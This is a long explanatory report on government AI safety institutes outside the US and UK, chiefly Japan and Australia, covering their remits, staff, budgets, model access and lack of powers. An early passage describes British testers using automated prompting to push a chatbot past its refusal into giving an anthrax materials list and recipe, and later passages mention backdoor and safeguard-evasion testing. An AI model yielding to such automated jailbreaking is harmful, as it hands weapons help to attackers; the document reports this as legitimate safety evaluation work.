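# Government AI safety institutes outside the US and UK: remits, staff, powers and the charge of symbolism

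## What an AI safety institute is and how to tell whether it can test anything

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that studies the safety of AI systems, tests them, or develops methods for others to test them. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France, India and Australia have since set up such a body or given the role to an existing one. Not all of them have "safety" in their names. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and France's is the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security.

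The first institutes concentrated on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They mainly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. In May 2026 The Indian Express described a test in London in which four specialists at the British institute asked a chatbot how to make anthrax as a weapon. It refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. This is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. Other evaluations measure ability. For example, the same institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

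Testing a model takes more than scoring its answers to a list of questions. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, points out that a model's performance depends increasingly on the software around it, so testers have to try several set-ups to find the best it can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of output to check whether the model solved a problem by brute force, or failed only because the question was faulty. An institute without the staff, computers or model access for this can still write guidance and attend summits, so from outside it may look much like an institute that can run these tests.

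### How it differs from a regulator, a standards body and a university laboratory

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) identifies three features common to the British, American and Japanese institutes: they are technical government institutions, they have a clear mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and they have no regulatory powers. Unlike a regulator, such an institute cannot demand documents, forbid a product or impose a fine, so it has to rely on voluntary cooperation. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared the functions of ten such bodies in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) and found that only the European Union's AI Office had a regulatory role.

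Araujo and colleagues see some advantage in the lack of powers, because a small expert body can avoid the procedures and political fights that come with enforcement. They also suggest that companies open their models to a government institute partly because they risk stricter rules if they refuse. This gives the institute some leverage, but it depends on the government's willingness to regulate and shrinks once companies stop believing the threat.

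An institute is harder to distinguish from a standards body. A standards body writes procedures and requirements for a whole industry, and it can do so without examining any particular product. An institute may contribute to such documents, but it is also supposed to run tests itself. The American institute is part of a standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Araujo and colleagues record a criticism that institutes may duplicate what standards bodies already do.

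A university laboratory may have equally good researchers, but it lacks the standing of a government body, which helps an institute negotiate access to unreleased models and obtain sensitive information from other agencies. In return, a government institute gives up some openness. According to The Indian Express, the British institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. These categories also overlap, since Singapore gave the role to a centre at Nanyang Technological University and South Korea put its institute inside a government-funded research organisation.

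CSIS hopes that institutes will come to resemble the US agency that crash-tests cars and gives them star ratings for safety. The comparison is useful but limited. According to ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that agency also publishes its crash data and prescribes national standards. An AI safety institute can publish its data if its government allows it, but it cannot prescribe standards without regulatory powers.

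### How the model spread

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

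At the next summit, on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The statement, which was not binding, announced a "shared ambition" to develop an international network and listed things that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models and building evaluations together. It also described institutes broadly, commending public or government-backed institutions that facilitate "AI safety research, testing, and/or developing guidance". Under that wording, a body that writes guidance but never tests a model still qualifies.

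The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was a member although it had not signed in Seoul, and Germany and Italy were not members although they had. Members did not need to have an institute. The founding *Mission Statement* presented the Network as a gathering of the leaders of "our respective AI safety institutes and offices", but CSIS noted at the time that Kenya and Australia had yet to say clearly whether they would establish an institute. CSIS suggested that future applicants should first show a minimum of expertise. The Network still had the same ten members in 2026, which did not include India, although India has an institute.

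Governments also dropped the word "safety" from some of these bodies' names in 2025. In June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, the change left its main role more or less intact. In December, after a meeting in San Diego, the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes was now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. MLex also reported the change in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

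The new name describes what members do together, which is mostly to compare methods, partly through joint tests of the same models. They met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed a first guide to best practice for independent evaluators. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose a benchmark, make results comparable and draw out a model's best performance.

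The American body has changed its name again. President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and the body is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Here, "the US Center" refers to the body under either of its recent names.

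### The British and American yardsticks

Published counts of the British staff conflict. The AI Security Institute gives "100+ technical staff" on its main page about itself, while another page of its website still gives "over 30". The Indian Express put the number of employees at roughly 100. The figure of 30 almost certainly dates from an earlier stage of recruitment. The institute lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately from its technical staff, so the whole workforce must be larger than 100, and the newspaper probably took the technical count for the total. A total of about 200 would be consistent with the technical count. The technical count is the useful one for judging whether a body can test models.

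The institute has £66 million per financial year. The Indian Express reports £360 million, which looks like funding over several years, since it would last about five and a half years at that rate. The institute also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion.

The US Center is much smaller. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). IFP counts about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan, which another federal fund spread over 2025 and 2026. This difference explains why published comparisons disagree. £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate in The Indian Express. That is nearly nine times the $10 million appropriation, close to the one-to-eight ratio that ABC News gives. It is just under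 six times the $15 million total, which matches the "almost six times" in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Transformer also puts the British staff at more than three times the size of the American. If that refers to technical staff, the US Center has about thirty. This is consistent with its $10 million budget. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs around $350,000 a year in total, so the budget would pay for fewer than thirty before the Center bought any computing.

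IFP estimates that the US Center needs $26 million a year for a limited programme, with basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the gravest risks, and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind a bill to establish the Center in law, thinks it needs closer to $100 million, though his bill provides $20 million. A smaller country could skip some of the Center's tasks, such as tracking Chinese competitors, but these estimates still give an idea of the scale of funding required. In late 2024 CSIS found that most members of the Network had annual budgets of around $10 million, and that the more established institutes employed some 20 to 30 people.

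### Five questions to ask of each institute

Budget and headcount do not settle the matter, since a well-funded body may lack access to models and a small one may do good work on a narrow problem. Five questions bring out the differences:

1. What is its legal basis, and who controls it?
2. Does it have its own technical staff and computing, or does it rely on secondees and contractors?
3. Which models can it reach, and does it reach them before or after release?
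4. Has it published test results on named systems?
5. Does any decision depend on its findings?

**Legal basis and control.** A body has a statutory basis when an act of parliament establishes it or gives it duties and powers. Without one, a minister can rename, redirect or close it. At the US Center, for example, the White House removed the new director four days into the job in April 2026, and by November the Center had no permanent head. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three of the Center's senior officials into the White House.

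**Staff.** A secondee is an official or researcher on loan from another organisation, sometimes part-time. Secondees can write guidelines and represent a country abroad, but they are less suited to evaluating models, which needs people who do this work constantly and keep up with new models. Such people are expensive. The British institute pays up to £145,000 a year below the senior leadership, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies to work there.

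**Access to models.** Anyone with suitable computers can download and test an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its trained parameters. Most other models can be tested once they are on sale, but testing them before release requires the developer's agreement. In the United States, companies take part voluntarily, according to NIST. The British institute has pre-release access to leading models, and in April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public for fear of what it could do in cyberattacks. Even the British testers do not learn how the companies train their models.

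**Published results.** A test report on a named model lets outsiders see what an institute can do and check its methods. A toolkit or set of guidelines does not show that anyone has used it. An institute that publishes nothing may still be testing models, but the public has no way to tell. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials told the US Center in June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments while it continued testing internally. US Senator Budd wrote to the White House about the reports later that month (Budd, 2026). NIST's website does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released on 16 June, so the stop may not have been immediate or complete.

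**Effect on decisions.** Another test is whether an institute's work can affect a decision by a regulator, a minister or a company, even if none of them has a legal duty to act on it. The British institute cannot order anyone to do anything, but it passes the weaknesses it finds to developers, who try to fix them. Transformer observes that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the US Center. Nobody in the American government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the US Center either. The French institute has recommended much the same test to other evaluators, saying that before they start, they should be clear which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step.

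An institute can do well on one of these questions and badly on the others. Suppose a parliament creates a national AI safety institute by law, with a secure budget line and a director whom ministers cannot dismiss. Its legal basis is firmer than the US Center's. But its fourteen staff are on loan from the telecommunications ministry for two days a week, and none of them has run an evaluation. It has no computers that could run a large open-weight model, and no developer has agreed to let it test anything before release. It publishes an annual guide to good practice, without results for any named system. When the health ministry buys a chatbot for the country's hospitals, it does not have to ask for the institute's opinion and does not do so.

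## Japan: an institute its own government found unable to evaluate models

Japan's AI Safety Institute resembles the imaginary institute just described, except that no parliament created it. It has about thirty staff, some of whom also work elsewhere, and it has published many guides. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office's draft paper on strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), concluded that the institute had been unable to evaluate AI models itself. By then the government had set aside far more money for it and told it to grow to 200 people.

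Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the institute in December 2023, a month after the summit at Bletchley Park, and it opened in February 2024. Its deputy director, Kenji Hiramoto, says in an interview, Mynavi News' *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI* (2026), that it was set up quickly because officials were already drafting AI guidelines for companies and Japan wanted to join the international effort early enough to help lead it. The government put the institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body now called the Innovation Platform Agency. A 2024 cabinet strategy then designated it as the country's central institution for AI safety, according to the institute's own overview (J-AISI, 2026).

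The institute's original remit was to study safety evaluation and consider standards for it, to consider methods for carrying out evaluations, and to work with similar bodies abroad. The remit did not mention running evaluations. The Cabinet Office later found the institute unable to do this, but nobody had clearly given it that job in 2024.

The institute has no regulatory power. It issues neither fines nor approvals, according to *Post Election Japan*, a client note from the law firm Hogan Lovells. The firm still advises foreign companies to take the institute's guides seriously. Japan has no general AI regulation like Europe's, so the firm considers penalties a smaller risk to companies there than customers rejecting a system because its maker cannot show that it is safe. The guides can therefore have some influence, but this depends on customers asking for evidence of safety.

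Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute, from the police and the defence ministry to the agriculture ministry, along with five research and technology organisations, including the IPA itself. A council under the Cabinet Office sets government policy for the institute, and a steering committee reviews its projects. A secretariat inside the IPA does the institute's work. The IPA answers to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and the Digital Agency. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami, chairs the steering committee. She holds the director's post part-time and is also group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo Holdings (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*).

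### Guides, a tool and standards

The institute's first product was a point-by-point comparison of Japan's AI Guidelines for Business with the risk-management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. Hiramoto sees such work partly as a way to help trade, because manufacturers get confused if every country has different rules. In his view, agreement on evaluation methods also makes it easier for Japanese suppliers to sell abroad and for Japanese customers to use foreign products.

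The institute's main publications are two guides, one on what the developer or provider of an AI system should check when evaluating its safety and one on red teaming. According to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the institute revised both in March 2025. It extended the first to systems that handle images and other material as well as text, and added a worked example to the second. In the example, testers took a system that looks up outside documents and uses them in its answers. They wrote down what could go wrong, devised attacks that might cause it, tried the attacks and reported the results. The guide includes the documents from these steps so that a company can copy the procedure. The institute had therefore taken part in at least one practical test by early 2025, though on a prototype application rather than a frontier model.

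In 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted the Japanese institute among those with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI. The institute's own definition of AI safety is much wider and includes fairness, privacy, security and transparency, which helps explain the range of its publications. Between December 2025 and March 2026 it released a guidebook on data quality, a handbook on responding to AI incidents and a guide for companies that want to appoint a chief AI officer. The last covers management and procurement but not the technical details of particular models. These guides may help Japanese companies that are introducing AI, but very little of this work requires the institute to examine a model.

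The institute came closer to testing in September 2025, when it released an evaluation tool and a dataset. Companies that wanted to follow the two guides had to turn their advice into specific test questions and data, which took expertise and much trial and error. The tool does part of this work. The institute published the source code, so anyone can use or adapt the tool for free.

A month later it set up a task force with about ten companies to find out where the tool did and did not fit their problems. It plans to use their comments to improve the tool from the 2026 fiscal year, which began in April. About 100 people attended a public meeting on the subject in February 2026. Companies have shown some interest, but these figures don't measure how many have tested a product with the tool or changed one as a result.

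The institute also has a standards team, which Hiramoto considers important to its work. He says AI is hard to certify because a conventional product stays as safe as it was when it passed inspection, but a car or computer now receives new software after it is sold, so the original certificate may no longer apply. The team is working on a certification that would combine a test of the product with an audit of how its maker manages updates. Its members also help draft international standards and chair committees that write the Japanese versions.

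### The Cabinet Office's assessment

The Cabinet Office counted 31 staff in April 2026, including people with concurrent posts at the IPA or at RIKEN, a national research institute. Two months earlier, Hiramoto had said that about 20 worked full-time and about 10 also had another job. He said the institute had a good reputation abroad for how much it published with so few people.

Officials described the institute's staff and budget as overwhelmingly smaller than those of its British and American counterparts. The difference in staff is clear for the British institute, which has about 200, but less clear for the American one. The Cabinet Office's table lists about 30 people at the US Center, on 2024 figures, while the Japanese institute's annual report puts its own staff at about 60. A comparison in a South Korean newspaper, Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (September 2026),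 put the American evaluation staff at 34.

The higher figure may include people who do not run tests. If the lower figures are about right, Japan had nearly as many people as the US Center but far less money. The table lists ¥380 million for Japan and $10 million, or about ¥1.5 billion, for the US Center. The US Center had agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, while the Japanese staff mostly wrote guidance and coordinated other people's work.

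At the very end of the paper, the officials concluded that the institute lacked the resources and organisation for technical research on evaluation, and so had been unable to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. They pointed out that institutes abroad had their own test facilities and computing, and tested frontier models before release.

They also found that the institute depended on others for its technical results. Japan's national research institutes know a good deal about AI safety, but the new institute had not managed to direct their work and only used what they produced. For example, the National Institute of Informatics built a dataset for making the output of Japanese language models safer, and the AI Safety Institute supplied it to other countries under its own name. The AI Safety Institute had also recently begun to hire private contractors. NEC and others developed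 a tool that automatically checks whether an AI system produces harmful information, and the institute published that under its own name too. This was probably the evaluation tool of September 2025. If so, contractors did much of the work on the institute's most technical product.

The institute also left some national security risks unexamined. It did not check whether a model might malfunction by design, steer its users towards particular ideas, or contain backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently on certain inputs. A government considering a foreign model for its own offices would want to know about all of these.

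The officials blamed a lack of people and money. They wrote that the institute had therefore only produced and supplied AI safety guides for companies.

The Cabinet Office had an interest in giving a bleak account of the institute, because the same paper set out a plan to expand it and raised the possibility of the Cabinet Office becoming one of its supervising ministries. The paper also lists Japan's leading work on joint testing in the International Network among the institute's main achievements, and that work would be hard to do without some technical staff. But the institute's own annual report is consistent with the paper's main finding. Under future plans, the institute wrote that it would "start building an evaluation environment", which would later allow it to evaluate the misuse of frontier models, and this implies that it could not yet do so.

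### The institute's own account of its difficulties

The institute published that report on 31 March 2026, and the Cabinet Office's paper is dated a week later. In a section on the challenges of what it calls its special situation, the institute says, like the Cabinet Office, that skilled people are hard to find. It adds that restrictions on the treatment of civil servants make recruitment harder.

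It then raises a problem that more money would not solve. J-AISI describes itself as a "virtual organization" with many participating bodies. Its people work under different information-management policies and systems and several layers of governance, which makes it difficult to respond flexibly and promptly. The differences in information policy are a risk for a body that hopes to receive confidential information from AI developers. The Cabinet Office seems to have recognized this, because it proposed using Japan's security-clearance system at the institute.

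The two explanations overlap but imply different remedies. A larger budget and more staff should be enough if the Cabinet Office is right, but if the institute is right, it also needs to answer to fewer bodies, or at least to follow one set of rules. People the Cabinet Office consulted in March 2026 made similar complaints. They wanted the institute to set priorities that matched its resources, and they wanted a regular forum where the partner organisations could speak frankly. One comment was that there was nowhere to discuss what position Japan should take abroad.

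### From 30 people to 200

The expansion had begun before the Cabinet Office wrote its assessment. In December 2025, the draft of the government's first AI Basic Plan, a national strategy under the 2025 AI law, called for the institute to "immediately" roughly double its staff of about 30, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December.

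Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had gone further four days earlier, on 19 December, when she told two ministers to aim for 200 people, to match Britain, and to draw them from every ministry, from industry and from universities. The same day, a committee of her Liberal Democratic Party published an urgent proposal with a nearer-term goal of 60. The party wanted AI developers around the world to commission the institute to evaluate their frontier models before release. It accepted that the institute would at first have to rely on other public bodies and private companies for these evaluations, and would build its own capacity later.

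The Cabinet Office's draft roadmap of April 2026 is more modest than the prime minister's instruction. It foresees 60 people in the 2026 fiscal year and 100 by the 2028 fiscal year, which ends in March 2029, and does not reach 200. According to the roadmap, Britain was by then aiming for 300, so Japan could meet its targets and still fall further behind the institute it wanted to match.

The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 provided ¥8.8 billion to strengthen Japan's institute, about 23 times the ¥380 million in the previous year's supplementary budget. At the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's paper, this is about £44 million, or two-thirds of the British institute's annual budget. It is also more than IFP's estimate of the cost of a limited American testing programme.

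However, the ¥8.8 billion has to pay for more than tests of frontier models. The Cabinet Office planned to spend it on methods for checking the safety of Japanese-language output, on guidelines and checking tools for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and on research into robots that work alongside people. The part dealing directly with frontier models was a study of how to evaluate them in advance, as a step towards a dedicated test facility. A supplementary budget is also a one-off sum, which makes it hard to offer researchers secure jobs. Partly for this reason, the party had asked for regular grants from both the Cabinet Office and METI.

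To find staff quickly, the Cabinet Office began asking other ministries for 13 secondees in mid-February 2026. Most were to be of junior or middle rank, arriving between April and July and staying for one or two years. Three would handle administration such as contracts and personnel, and one would deal with institutes abroad. Five would work on guidelines, data quality and certification in fields such as health care and finance. Three would cover AI security and national security, and one would survey how people use AI. None of the job descriptions includes running tests on models, although the security posts might involve it. The secondees could therefore bring the institute close to 45 people without much improving its ability to evaluate models.

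That ability depends more on the researchers and engineers the institute hires itself, and so on what it can pay them. The party proposed letting the institute offer experts higher and more flexible salaries than civil servants receive. This would bring it closer to the British institute, which pays up to £145,000.

The party also wanted the Cabinet Office to become a joint supervisor of the institute's work, which requires a change in the law. Officials intended to examine this in the spring of 2026. At the start of July the institute's overview still placed the IPA under METI and the Digital Agency. Joint supervision would give the Cabinet Office, which leads on AI policy, formal responsibility for the institute and a reason to pay for it. But it would add another supervisor to a body that already complains of too many layers.

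### What the institute is now supposed to evaluate

The Cabinet Office wants to combine what it describes as the best features of other countries' systems. Companies and public bodies would develop benchmarks together, as it believes they do in Singapore, Canada and South Korea, and the government would be able to evaluate models itself, as in Britain and America. If rules became necessary, the institute would help ministries write them. The roadmap sets aside the first year for building an evaluation facility. Testing would follow, and would cover, for example, whether a model helps people make chemical or biological weapons or deepfakes.

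The government revised its AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026, less than seven months after adopting the first. Nation Thailand, carrying a report by the Japanese agency Jiji Press, linked the early revision to rapid advances in AI, including Anthropic's Mythos model. The Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE BASIC PLAN* (2026) describes the institute as already "responsible for the technical evaluation of AI models", although the same office had found three months earlier that the institute could not do this.

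The new plan gives the institute a clearer job than it had in 2024. The institute is to evaluate frontier models to help prevent threats to national security, assess how capable models are in cyberattack and defence, and gather reports of vulnerabilities and incidents from abroad. The government promises more technical staff and better test facilities, but the plan's passages on the institute set no target for its size, neither the roadmap's 60 nor the prime minister's 200.

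Perhaps the most useful promise in the government's plan is to create a way for test results to feed into rules, guidelines and the work of ministries. At present no ministry has to act on the institute's findings. One possible route for the results is Article 16 of the AI law, under which the government investigates cases such as deepfakes and copyright infringement. The Cabinet Office wants the institute to give technical support to these investigations.

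Access to models is less certain. On 29 October 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei visited Takaichi, the company and the institute signed a memorandum of cooperation. They agreed to share information and good practice on evaluating models, to develop tools and benchmarks for measuring capabilities and risks, and to exchange views on where the technology is going. The Cabinet Office's summary mentions no right to test a model before release. In its April paper, the office does foresee evaluations of new products from companies that have signed such memoranda, so officials evidently hope the agreements will lead to testing. In May 2026 OpenAI became the second company to sign one.

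By October 2026 the institute had published at least one evaluation of named models. 春夏冬 mentions a test of how well models could develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored an average of 2.80 out of 16, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.22. The institute judged the ability of open-weight models in this field "limited". A low score may also reflect how hard the testers tried to get the best out of a model. Even so, this work differs in kind from the guides of 2024 and 2025, and it addresses part of the Cabinet Office's criticism. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so the institute must have tested it within about four months of release. It did not need early access because the model is open-weight.

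Other signs of growth are indirect. By July the institute had replaced its six teams with three, including one for evaluation and research. Edaily reported in September that South Korea's institute was well behind Japan's in budget and computing. The benchmark project has also progressed, and now has eight groups working on subjects such as bias, information leaks, AI agents and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Nearly 500 people attended a meeting about it in May.

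On 8 and 9 October the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop, with 30 participants. The Japanese side presented the benchmark project and its trials in health care and robotics. The Korean side described its model evaluations and its red teaming of systems that handle more than text. The two sides also compared ways of testing models in different languages and cultures. They did not announce a signed agreement or a plan for a joint project.

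## Australia: from a small advisory unit to a proposed regulator's testing arm

Australia set up its AI Safety Institute two years after Japan set up its own, and gave it much less money. In November 2026, however, the Australian government announced a law that would require the makers of the most advanced models to allow independent evaluation. Japan has not announced such a law. A new regulator would enforce the Australian law, and the institute would contribute technical expertise. At the time of the announcement, the institute had a budget of A$29.9 million over four years, and its head had been in place for about six months.

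### From the Seoul summit to an institute inside a department

In *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, the industry minister, Tim Ayres (2025), called the institute a commitment that Australia had signed up to at the Seoul summit of May 2024. But the statement Australia signed there was not binding and did not require it to create an institute.

The institute replaced an AI advisory body that the government announced in 2024. That body was expected to develop mandatory guardrails, according to *AI on a budget* by Jennifer Dudley-Nicholson of the Australian Associated Press. The guardrails were to be legal requirements for high-risk uses of AI, and Ed Husic, then industry minister, supported them. Husic later lost his post, and Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, wrote that the government, re-elected in 2025, had reportedly dropped its plans for a dedicated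 AI law.

Australia created its institute just as it was stepping back from binding rules. In late 2025, an AI company that withheld its models from the institute had little reason to fear that stricter rules would follow. The government released its National AI Plan after announcing the institute. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Rajesh Johnsam, a lecturer at Flinders University's business school, asked whether the plan put the cart before the horse, since it had no mandatory guardrails and AI safety came only in its seventh, eighth and ninth actions.

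Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, announced the institute in late November 2025. Ayres expected it to be "up and running early in 2026" and promised it would have all the capabilities it needed. But the government was still setting it up at the end of April, and its head started work in May.

### What the institute may and may not do

The announcement, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025), gave the institute the job of evaluating new AI capabilities, carrying out technical assessments, publishing research, sharing information and advising where laws might need to change. Its remit therefore included testing from the start, unlike that of Japan's institute.

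One sentence of the announcement went further, saying that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". The National AI Plan makes clear that the institute does not enforce the law itself. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, existing agencies and regulators remain responsible for AI harms in their own fields, and the institute supports them with independent advice. If a shop's chatbot misled its customers, for example, the consumer regulator would still deal with it. The institute could explain how the chatbot worked but could not order the shop to switch it off.

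The institute has no statutory basis and sits inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The department advertised the post of general manager at Band 1, the lowest of the three senior executive bands in the Australian public service. A general manager at that level normally reports to the minister through two higher bands of executives and the head of the department. The department also advertised for a head of research and testing.

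The Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which houses the institute, also runs the National AI Centre. The Centre helps businesses adopt AI and turns the institute's findings into guidance for companies and the public. If this division of labour holds, the institute's staff can avoid much of the guide-writing that occupied their Japanese counterparts for two years. For technical help, the department lists the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency), the national science agency CSIRO, the wider intelligence community and technology companies.

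The arrangement also has a drawback, because the department's ministers want Australians to use more AI and control the body that is supposed to warn them about it. Ayres dismissed this worry in the Senate, saying he had "no apprehensions" about his department's capacity to give him "frank and fearless advice". No law protects the institute's independence, so its freedom to give such advice depends on the minister of the day.

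### The dispute over A$29.9 million

Senator David Pocock, an independent, had been asking for something like the institute since 2024. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, part of a committee report on AI that year, he wrote that there was "strong evidence about the need for a national AI safety centre". At Senate estimates, the hearings in which senators examine government spending, he asked Ayres why the institute would receive so little compared with its British and Canadian counterparts, and why the government had not publicly announced the appointment of the institute's head. He also said the government was "really out of step with most Australians" on AI.

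Ayres replied that the institute had received "substantial investment" to monitor and test AI and make recommendations. He said it was only one part of the National AI Plan and that its capability would grow. He added that the government had deliberately set it up like the British and Canadian institutes, which also sit inside departments. The comparison is accurate, but it is not an answer to the question about money.

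Dudley-Nicholson reports that the institute received A$3.5 million of its A$29.9 million in the financial year that ended in June 2026. This leaves A$26.4 million for the next three years, or A$8.8 million a year. Dudley-Nicholson puts the British institute's funding at about A$120 million a year and Canada's at A$50 million over five years, or A$10 million a year. Australia's funding is therefore close to Canada's, especially after the first year, but Britain's is about 16 times Australia's four-year average.

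Ayres told the senators that the institute was recruiting more staff, but the government does not seem to have published a headcount. Britain's institute employs about 200 people on A$120 million. At the same cost per head, the Australian institute's A$8.8 million budget would pay for about 15. It could employ more people if it paid lower salaries and bought less computing, but they would be less well equipped to test large models.

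Some of the institute's potential recruits had already said this was too little. Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity, surveyed 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy in late 2025. More than half said a budget below A$10 million a year would stop them taking a role at the institute, according to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026). Failure First, an AI safety website, reports that 77% recommended at least A$25 million a year.

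Good Ancestors had already asked the Treasury for an institute in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025), so it was not a neutral pollster, and people who might work for such a body have an interest in its being well funded. The 77% should count for little. The answer about A$10 million is more useful because it concerns what the respondents would do, although some would probably accept a job that they told a pollster they would refuse. They worried more about bureaucracy than money, since 90% said that an overly bureaucratic culture would be a deal-breaker, and that is hard to rule out in an institute inside a government department.

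At the end of April 2026, independent MP Kate Chaney asked for up to A$100 million a year for Australia's AI Safety Institute, which would bring its funding close to the British level. In *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, she called the amount a rounding error in a federal budget of A$735 billion.

One was economic. She wrote that AI might add up to A$115 billion a year to the Australian economy by 2030, and that the business of testing and certifying it tends to gather in countries with credible institutions. She also thought that a government with its own experts would be less likely to regulate too heavily out of caution. These benefits are plausible but very hard to measure. Good Ancestors, which made a similar case, put the possible gain from AI at between A$45 billion and A$600 billion a year, and neither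 figure separates out how much of the gain would depend on the institute.

Chaney also argued that funding gave Britain's institute the chance to test Anthropic's Mythos model early, a chance Australia did not have. Money surely helps, because a developer gains little from showing an unreleased model to people who cannot find its faults. But it does not explain everything, since OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to early testing by the far smaller US Center. Both companies are based in the US, so they had other reasons to cooperate with a US government body. More money would make Australia a more useful partner for such companies, but it would not oblige them to share anything.

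### The first months of work

Two unnamed sources told Australia's ABC News (2026) that Kate Conroy had started as the institute's general manager in May. She is a philosopher and air force reservist who had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on AI. When the government announced the institute, Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland had told Information Age that it needed someone focused on frontier AI and "with credibility in Silicon Valley", who could negotiate with companies for access. Conroy is known for responsible AI, a broader field that also covers the fairness and proper use of ordinary systems.

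In July she told the AI Safety Forum, a meeting at the University of Sydney, that the institute would address both immediate harms to Australians, especially the most vulnerable, and the risks of frontier models. In the Good Ancestors survey, 58.2% of experts favoured covering both, while 30.6% preferred to concentrate on catastrophic risks. Covering both is a lot to ask of so few people, because studying how chatbots affect isolated teenagers requires few of the same skills as testing whether a model can break into a network.

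The institute's first major partnership was with Britain. On 25 May 2026, Charlton and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed a memorandum of understanding in Canberra. According to the British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, the two institutes will share information on what frontier models can do, compare ways of evaluating them and pass on research findings. The agreement also allows staff exchanges.

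The staff exchanges may be the most valuable part of the agreement for Australia. An Australian evaluator who spent a year in London would work beside people who constantly test unreleased models, and could bring back methods that are hard to learn from a published report. The British account of the agreement does not mention giving Australia access to any model. Britain may also be limited in what it can share, because some of its knowledge of unreleased models comes from companies that expect confidentiality.

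Charlton gave the fullest account of the institute's work in a speech to the same forum in July. He warned that powerful models "are already doing things their creators never intended" and described the institute as "a national testing capability". Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, summarises the tasks he set out in *Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026): to analyse and test new models, help regulators and other agencies respond to them, and influence how AI is developed and governed internationally.

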